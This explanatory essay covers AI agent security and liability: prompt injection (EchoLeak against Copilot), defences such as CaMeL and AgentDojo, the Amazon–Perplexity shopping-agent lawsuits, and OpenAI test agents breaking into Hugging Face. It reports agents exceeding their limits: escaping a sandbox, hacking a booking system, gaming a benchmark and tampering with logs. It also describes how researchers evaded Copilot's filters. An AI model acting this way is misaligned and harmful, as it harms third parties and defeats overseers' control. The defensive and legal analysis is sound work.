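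In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to break its developer's safety rules. Willison complains that programmers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as the model developer's problem, when it can expose their own customers' data. The harm depends on the tools a model can use. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text may be harmless to a chatbot and dangerous to an agent that can write to a database.

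An agent that follows a stranger's instructions is a confused deputy, a program misled into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy's original example, from 1988, was a compiler (a program that translates other programs) with permission to write to a folder that held a company's billing records. A user without access to those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. Similarly, the refund agent can read the shop's order database, which a stranger can't. If a stranger's email gets the agent to look up other people's orders and send them to him, the agent makes every request with the shop's valid credentials.

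### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's data. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs, and it can read the user's emails and any files the user can open.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. An employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about her work. Copilot retrieves material that seems relevant, and if that includes the attacker's email, the model follows the instructions in it. Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, but the program that displayed its answers automatically loaded some content from the internet, and the request for that content could carry private data to the attacker. The employee had to use Copilot but didn't have to click on anything.

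According to *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs' summary of its own research, the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat history, the files Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for catching planted instructions, its filter for outgoing links, and its list of approved websites.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue of security flaws, rates EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customer was harmed, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's advisory also said nobody had exploited it. Customers can't easily check these claims, because Microsoft runs the servers and the researchers had shown that Copilot's answer could conceal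 the email's role.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but the known leaks were the researchers' own demonstrations. Willison lists similar demonstrations against more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Aim Labs claims only that EchoLeak was the first such exploit in a widely used product that didn't depend on specific user behaviour, such as pointing the assistant at the malicious text.

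Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a fix, and that it took that long partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about the problem.

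The repair blocked this way of getting data out, but Copilot still reads emails from strangers. Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 2026) describes another critical flaw that let outsiders obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft had published a separate advisory with the same title in May.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can write, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The refund agent has all three abilities, because it reads the order database and customers' emails and can send emails. Removing any one of them stops an attacker from stealing data this way.

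| Condition removed | Change to the refund agent | Why the leak fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | `look_up_order` returns only the items and prices in the sender's own order | The agent has no other customer's data |
| Untrusted text | Customers choose the order and the damaged item from a menu, and staff read any comments | No stranger's text reaches the model |
| A way out | Code sends a fixed confirmation to the customer's address on file | Nothing the model writes leaves the shop |

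The fixed wording in the last row matters because restricting the agent to customers on file would achieve little if it could still write the message. An attacker could become a customer by buying something. The shop would also have to remove less obvious ways to send data out, such as a web search tool, because a search query can carry data to another company's server. If the database contains delivery notes that customers typed, it is a source of untrusted text as well as private data.

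Preventing data leaks doesn't stop every attack. A hidden instruction to refund an undamaged kettle can work without private data or outgoing email, so the shop still needs its refund caps.

Vendors usually restrict how an assistant can send data out, because an assistant that can't read private data or outside text is much less useful. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the web requests an attacker could use to extract data. Even in this mode, planted text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. Willison likes that ordinary code enforces the limits, but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect users against a determined attacker.

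Limits enforced by code can have gaps too. Anthropic restricted which web addresses Claude's page-reading tool could visit, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found an exception in the rule and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent use text from strangers without that text determining the agent's actions. It develops Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design and describes how the parts fit together.

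A planning model receives only trusted instructions and writes a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step involves untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value. In the refund agent's case the trusted instructions come from the shop, and the plan might look like this:

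```
number, item = quarantined_model("Which order and item?", email)
order = look_up_order(number)
issue_refund(order, price of item in order)
send_email(order.customer, standard_confirmation)
```

The planner can write this without seeing the email. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model return the wrong order number, but it couldn't add a fifth line that sends the order list to a stranger.

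A wrong order number could still cause a refund on someone else's order. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The shop's policy could deny any refund on an order that doesn't belong to the email's sender. These policies resemble Progent's argument rules but can also depend on where a value came from. Like those rules, they wouldn't prevent the original kettle mistake.

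CaMeL's main drawback is that it is less flexible. It would handle a request like "do what Alice's email asks" poorly, because the planner has no access to the email that contains the steps.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built from simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. For each of the four settings, the team also wrote attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and planted instructions in data the agent would read. Pairing each task with each goal in its setting produces 629 attack cases. The Slack setting, for instance, has 21 tasks and five goals, which make 105 of these cases.

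AgentDojo measures how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code grades the results, because planted text that misled the agent might also mislead a model used as a grader.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 Slack attacks with every model tested, even with its policies switched off. Separating planning from reading was therefore enough to stop these attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. In the paper that introduced CaMeL, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

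*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses mandatory access control instead. An administrator labels the tools and data sources in advance, and software tracks how information moves between them and blocks forbidden paths. In a smart home, a rule could stop an agent from opening the front door after reading a guest's message. The paper reports that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo and that the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one, though it measured task completion on other tests. It assumes that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, which wasn't true of PocketOS's agent.

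CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a group its own copy of CaMeL. One agent summarised untrusted data and included the summary in a request to another. The second agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, including a planted instruction that had survived in the summary. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent had its own copy. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded. This change reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

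Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a defence can stop a fixed set of attacks and still be weak. Even if the 105 Slack attacks had been independent random draws, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3%, and real attackers look for whatever works. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its design keeps the planner from reading the attacker's text, provided that nobody passes that text along as an instruction.

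Claude Code's auto mode has no such separation, so the argument that it is safe depends more on testing. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch an attack hidden in an ordinary-looking software package.

AgentDojo also omits some useful kinds of outside text. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, with longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. A supplier's email might explain how to return a faulty kettle, and an agent that ignored all such instructions would be safe but unable to return the kettle.

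Several recent designs try to recover these lost tasks. Some systems treat everything an agent does after reading untrusted text as tainted, which can leave the agent unable to finish. *APPA* (2026) addresses this by having the agent read the text in a separate branch that can return only answers in a fixed format. In tests other than AgentDojo, it completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (November 2026) describes further work on continuing blocked tasks and on enforcing data restrictions across tasks and agents.

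### When nobody can reach the attacker

Sending an email to steal data through someone's AI assistant is a crime in many countries, but the sender is usually anonymous or abroad, so a victim would have to try to hold the companies involved responsible. Nobody seems to have lost data through EchoLeak, but suppose an attacker had found it first and taken a law firm's client files.

Only Microsoft could have fixed Copilot. It had also chosen the default settings, which Aim Labs says very likely left organisations at risk. Microsoft could hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable, since it had built a classifier to detect it. But the firm would still have to show that Microsoft had taken too little care, and Microsoft could respond that it had three layers of protection and that no complete fix exists. Even if the firm won, the contract might limit its compensation.

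The firm also had some control, because organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails, as Aim Labs notes. It seems harsh to expect that of a law firm before anyone had published the flaw, since an assistant that ignores clients' emails is little use to a lawyer. A court could more fairly ask why one employee's Copilot had access to every client's files. The clients would probably claim against the firm first. In the European Union, data protection law lets people claim compensation from an organisation that mishandled their personal data. Once they have shown a breach and the resulting harm, the organisation has to prove that it was in no way responsible.

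The employee asked her assistant an ordinary question, and it is hard to see what she should have done differently. Training her to avoid suspicious links wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't require her to click one.

It is reasonable to ask more of someone who connects her own email, files and web tools to an agent. She is the deployer as well as the user, and Willison warns that vendors can't protect her from combinations she creates herself. But vendors also sell risky combinations ready-made. In November 2025, Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in Antigravity, its programming tool. It said it was working on a fix but didn't pay rewards for new reports of the problem.

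Optional protections make the user's responsibility less clear. If someone lost data with Lockdown Mode off, OpenAI might argue that they had declined a safeguard. But its security chief, Dane Stuckey, has said the setting is "not meant for everyone" and is for people at elevated risk, so an ordinary user would have a good reason to leave it off.

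## Shopping agents and whose permission they need

A shopping agent normally has its user's permission, but it acts on another company's website, and that company may not want it there. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that shopped on Amazon with its users' permission but without Amazon's.

### Comet in Amazon's shop

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional agent, the Assistant. At a user's request, the Assistant can log in to the user's Amazon account, look through products and start a purchase.

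Amazon's terms restrict AI agents to the public parts of its site and require them to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A browser can identify itself to a website through its user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its agents were not authorised in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's Assistant. Amazon (2025) demanded in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, and sued four days later.

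Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal computer-crime law, and added a claim under California's equivalent. It also alleged that Comet endangered customers' data and kept them from getting the best prices. Perplexity replied, in a post that CX Dive quotes, that Amazon did not believe in the right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to protect advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

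Amazon has a commercial motive to object, since it earns money from advertising, but that doesn't make its objection invalid. Comparing a shopping agent to a customer's employee doesn't help Perplexity much, because a shop can usually turn that employee away.

### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity's Comet agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site until the court decides the case. Her central finding was that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

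She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Power Ventures ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together. It kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The borrower needs permission from both the friend, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the building.

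Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a similar picture, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity". But when the court cancelled the injunction on 4 August, its reason was that Perplexity probably hadn't entered Amazon's computers at all.

That conclusion depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page. The browser carries them out on the user's computer, and only the browser communicates with Amazon.

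The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, and the Assistant was "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It was therefore the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason. The state's definition of access may be broader, but it too applies to the person who gains or causes the access.

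The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people into criminals for using an AI browser. American courts generally resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and this one provides for both criminal penalties and civil claims.

Perplexity won because the court treated the Assistant as a tool used by the customer, rather than as something like an employee. If a human assistant had entered Amazon's systems after Amazon had barred him, the court couldn't have said that only his employer was there. Treating software as a tool made Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, but here it protected the company that supplied the software.

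Showing that the Assistant isn't a person doesn't decide whether the user or Perplexity operates it, because companies use tools too and the law's "whoever" includes companies. The user chooses the task, but instructions from Perplexity's servers determine how the Assistant carries it out. The court's better argument is that those servers never contacted Amazon, but this makes the result depend on a technical choice that the shopper might not notice. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own computers and showed the user a picture of it, those computers would contact Amazon directly. Ropes & Gray warn that such a design might lead to a different result.

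Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, points to a similar, older case involving RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce concert tickets. The facts are murky, but on his reading RMG also helped the brokers route their requests in ways that were harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG in 2007 on several legal grounds. Goldman expects courts to examine how much a vendor helps its users, and thinks that at some undefined point the vendor could become the legally relevant actor.

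As ZwillGen observes, the August decision didn't determine whether a shopper's permission would have been enough if Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. It also didn't determine whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. The ruling concerned a temporary order, so Amazon could continue the lawsuit.

### Permission by contract

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

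The judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads continue (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's site directly when people use the assistant on those devices, the August reasoning will protect Perplexity much less.

Websites can also use contracts to refuse agents. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through the terms its users accept. In an earlier case, hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won a Ninth Circuit ruling in 2022 on the federal computer-crime law, but the trial court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

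Amazon has also enforced its terms without going to court. In September it blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

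Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse without its cooperation. A website that can recognise an agent can block it, whether or not the agent's access breaks computer-crime law. A website that can't may still be able to enforce its terms against the customer, for instance by closing her account. So a shopper whose agent runs in her own browser probably needs the site's permission under her contract with the site, even if the agent's vendor doesn't need it under computer-crime law. She may have accepted that condition years earlier without reading it.

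### The full fitness class

Comet's users at least wanted the purchases it made. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* briefly describes an Australian case in which a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class.

By Axios's account, the man asked the agent for a place in the class, not to break into anything or cancel someone else's booking. The agent could have joined a waiting list, checked the page for cancellations, emailed the studio or reported that the class was full. If it did what Axios reports, it chose a method that the man would probably have refused if an approval prompt had told him about the other customer.

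The user's exact words would matter. A person told "Get me into the six o'clock class" would ordinarily understand that hacking was not allowed. The user's position would be worse if he had said "Do whatever it takes" or had let the agent continue after it described its plan. The record of tool calls would show what the agent did, when the user could have known about it, and whether "hacked" means that the agent used a stolen password or merely sent a request that the booking system should have rejected.

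The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would be awkward here. If the user is the person who accesses a website through his agent, then this man accessed the booking system. But he may have intended only an ordinary booking, and the vendor may not have known about the intrusion either. Judge John Hinderaker asked in the Perplexity hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. If the answer is no, an agent could break into a computer without anyone having the intent that the law requires. (Claims against a model developer over its own agents' intrusions raise the same difficulty.)

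The person who lost the place would probably complain first to the studio, which had accepted the booking and could restore the place or refund the fee. A negligence claim against the user or the vendor wouldn't depend on intent to hack, but few people would sue over a missed class. The studio or its software supplier could prevent a repeat by having the booking system check that each cancellation comes from the person who made the booking or from authorised staff.

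### Who pays for the wrong kettle

Suppose the customer whose kettle arrived cracked asks her own shopping agent to buy a new electric kettle for under $50. The shop allows agents on its website. The agent orders a stovetop kettle for $45, and the shop's software accepts the order automatically.

A customer whose shopping agent orders a stovetop kettle has probably bought it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. The act defines an electronic agent as an automated program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person's review. The contract is between the customer and the shop, and according to the act's official comments, the necessary intention comes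 from how people program and use the machine. The customer therefore can't escape the purchase merely by proving that she never saw the order.

Section 10 of the act lets an individual cancel a transaction that results from her own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of the error, she must promptly notify the other party and take reasonable steps to return what she received, and she can't have used it or benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right in its terms. If the customer had typed 10 instead of 1 on a website that took her order without letting her check it, she could have cancelled.

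This provision fits her agent's mistake poorly because it refers to an error "made by the individual", and here the software made the error. Her lawyer could argue that the software was her instrument, so its errors were hers. Even if a court accepted that, the argument would probably fail. Most online shops display a summary of the order before the buyer confirms it, which gives the buyer an opportunity to correct it, and her agent received that summary and confirmed the order.

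Where section 10's special rules don't apply, the outcome depends on the ordinary law of mistake and the terms of the sale. American courts seldom release a buyer from a contract because of a mistake that only she made. They may do so if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An order for one $45 kettle gives the shop no reason to suspect a mistake, though an order for 400 kettles to a small flat might. If the product page had wrongly described the kettle as electric, or contained hidden instructions for agents to choose it, the shop would have caused the mistake.

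Otherwise she depends on the shop's returns policy and might have to pay the postage, unless the vendor's terms cover her costs.

### What a signed mandate records

The shop, meanwhile, worries that the customer will deny having authorised the purchase. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give shops and payment companies evidence of what a customer authorised. The protocol uses mandates, which are digital records with cryptographic signatures. The signer's device creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether that secret key signed the record and whether the record has changed since.

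The first version of AP2 had three mandates. The Intent Mandate recorded what the user wanted, the Cart Mandate recorded what the shop offered, and the Payment Mandate recorded the payment. The table shows their main fields as they might apply to the kettle.

| Mandate | Field | What it records | Kettle example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | `natural_language_description` | The request in words, which the agent writes and the user confirms | "An electric kettle for under $50" |
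| Intent | `merchants` | Shops the agent may use; if empty, any shop | The shop's name |
| Intent | `skus` | Codes of permitted products; if empty, any product | Empty |
| Intent | `requires_refundability` | Whether the item must be refundable | Yes |
| Intent | `user_cart_confirmation_required` | Whether the user must approve the final order | No |
| Intent | `intent_expiry` | When the agent's authority ends | Midnight on Sunday |
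| Cart | `contents` | The shop, items, prices, total and expiry time | One stovetop kettle, $45 |
| Cart | `merchant_authorization` | The shop's signature on those contents | Signed by the shop |
| Payment | `payment_mandate_contents` | The total, payment method, seller and time | $45 from her credit card |
| Payment | `user_authorization` | The user's signature, which covers the cart and the payment | See below |

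If the customer is present, she sees the final order and signs it. If she wants the agent to buy without asking again, she signs the Intent Mandate in advance, which is the main evidence that she authorized the purchase.

The signatures can settle a dispute over the price. If the shop charges $55, its signature on the $45 cart shows that it offered the lower amount. The signatures can also largely settle whether the customer approved the order. If she signed a cart that listed a stovetop kettle, she'll struggle to blame the agent for choosing it. But a signature doesn't show that she read the cart, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It also doesn't prove that she was holding the phone, since a thief who can unlock it may be able to sign too.

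In the example, she signed only the Intent Mandate. Comparing "electric" in her request with "stovetop" in the cart would show that the agent departed from her instruction. The protocol doesn't decide who pays for the error, but the record could help her under the law of mistake. If the agent had shown the shop her Intent Mandate before the sale, she could argue that the shop had reason to know the order was wrong.

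If she had asked only for "a kettle for under $50", the mandates would have matched, but she and the vendor could still have disagreed about whether the agent should have known she wanted an electric one. A product code in `skus` would have avoided this, because ordinary code could have rejected every other kettle. The first version had no field for a maximum price, so her $50 limit appeared only in a sentence that software had to interpret. Google planned to add fields for purchases made without the user present.

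The records also don't show what happens after the payment, such as whether the kettle arrived cracked or whether the vendor owes the customer anything for a poor choice.

An AP2 mandate records the customer's permission, but Amazon objected that Comet didn't have Amazon's permission. AP2 partly covers the shop's permission too, because the shop has to sign the cart and can decline if it doesn't want orders from agents. Comet didn't need Amazon to sign anything, because it used the same web pages that Amazon sends to every customer.

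## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, set the test and issued the credentials, and no customer had given the agents a task, so OpenAI was the model developer, deployer and user. There is little doubt that the agents were OpenAI's, but it is harder to say which law the company broke, if any, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack.

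### The test and the warnings

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find security flaws in software and exploit them. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure the most they could do, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the sandbox was meant to let the agents run commands and install software packages from an internal service, but give them no direct connection to the internet. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

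The trouble had started two months earlier, in other training runs. These are the main events in OpenAI's account:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training needed online files that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet and failed. |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another in the internal package service. |
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet by this date. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the notes and some forbidden internet access. |
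| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the test. On-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic made the service crash. Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
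| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the break-in and announce this publicly. |

The agents got out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face by exploiting software flaws at both companies and using credentials that other people had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator access across several groups of servers.

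Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test.

OpenAI learned partly by luck that it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its own investigators had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the break-in.

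### Why so many agents took part

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, although each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. About 700 took part in the break-in, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

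Each of these agents was a separate run with its own history. When an agent read the message board, other agents' messages entered its history, so a trick one run discovered became available to the rest. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes because they drew agents away from their assigned goals. The effect resembles prompt injection, except that the instructions came from other agents, not an outsider.

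OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions online. The independent investigators say that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it, including by attempting to tamper with logs. Both accounts could be right, since different agents may have been doing different things.

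The investigators had limited access. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the introduction reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That excludes May and June, when OpenAI had its best chances to prevent the attack, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI for an account of those months.

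OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists the messages, impossible tasks and a model trained to be persistent. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is good evidence that hopeless tasks drove agents to the message board, though it doesn't establish that all 198 were impossible.

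The word "rare" is harder to accept, because OpenAI's own review found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that training had rewarded some of this probing. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to read it, copied it and received full credit. A model rewarded often enough for this will probably look for ways around other obstacles too.

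In experiments OpenAI ran after the attack, the models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the instructions and harness that customers use. OpenAI also found that a second model that reviews risky tool calls, much like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI presents these preliminary results as reassurance for customers, but they also suggest that it had useful precautions available and left them out of the test. It had a good reason to remove safeguards that refuse all hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but a reviewer that blocked only actions outside the assigned target would have interfered much less.

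### Related incidents

In June, OpenAI's agents had also accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government apparently received a report of this only in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* mentions an allegation that the agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites. Hugging Face detected its intruders and could respond within days, but people whose records were held in the portal had to rely on someone else to notice. For the lawsuits, the date OpenAI itself found out matters more. If its staff knew in June that agents had entered a foreign government's system, the decision to resume testing on 7 July would look far worse.

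In similar incidents, misconfigured tests let models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reach systems they were not supposed to touch. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Some of the tests involved an outside contractor, so the company that trained the model may not have configured the environment that failed. A victim might then have claims against both the developer and the contractor, and the two could argue over which of them should have checked the internet connection. OpenAI has said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face one, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

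### A lawsuit from a group nobody hacked

Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, and in September the AI chipmaker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Its founder had decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

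LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, the state law that Amazon used against Perplexity. That act lets the owners of the computers or data involved sue, and LASST doesn't claim that anyone hacked it. So it sued under the state's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff seek a court order against business practices that violate another law.

Private plaintiffs can use the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. LASST claims that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack. A similar argument succeeded in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the state's supreme court allowed a doctors' association to sue over staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy, provided that the time was separate from the lawsuit. OpenAI could still argue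 that explaining the attack was part of LASST's normal work, since the group exists to make technology safer.

LASST asks for an order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops models. OpenAI acknowledges that the attack was serious but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### The states and the FTC

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the attack. The suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). They concern ChatGPT's effects on users, including alleged links to self-harm and violence. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls his "reckless and willful conduct". An executive isn't normally liable for a company's wrongs just because he runs it, so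 Florida will have to show what Altman himself did or approved.

In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked that court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and the Australian incident, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. It was apparently still pending in late October. These incidents may help Florida argue that OpenAI can't supervise itself, but they have little to do with whether ChatGPT harmed anyone in Florida.

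In Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, OpenAI responds that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It denies that ChatGPT was responsible for a shooting at Florida State University that is part of the dispute.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of these incidents when he sued. An incident is not necessarily a successful attack, and nobody outside the investigation can tell how serious most of them were.

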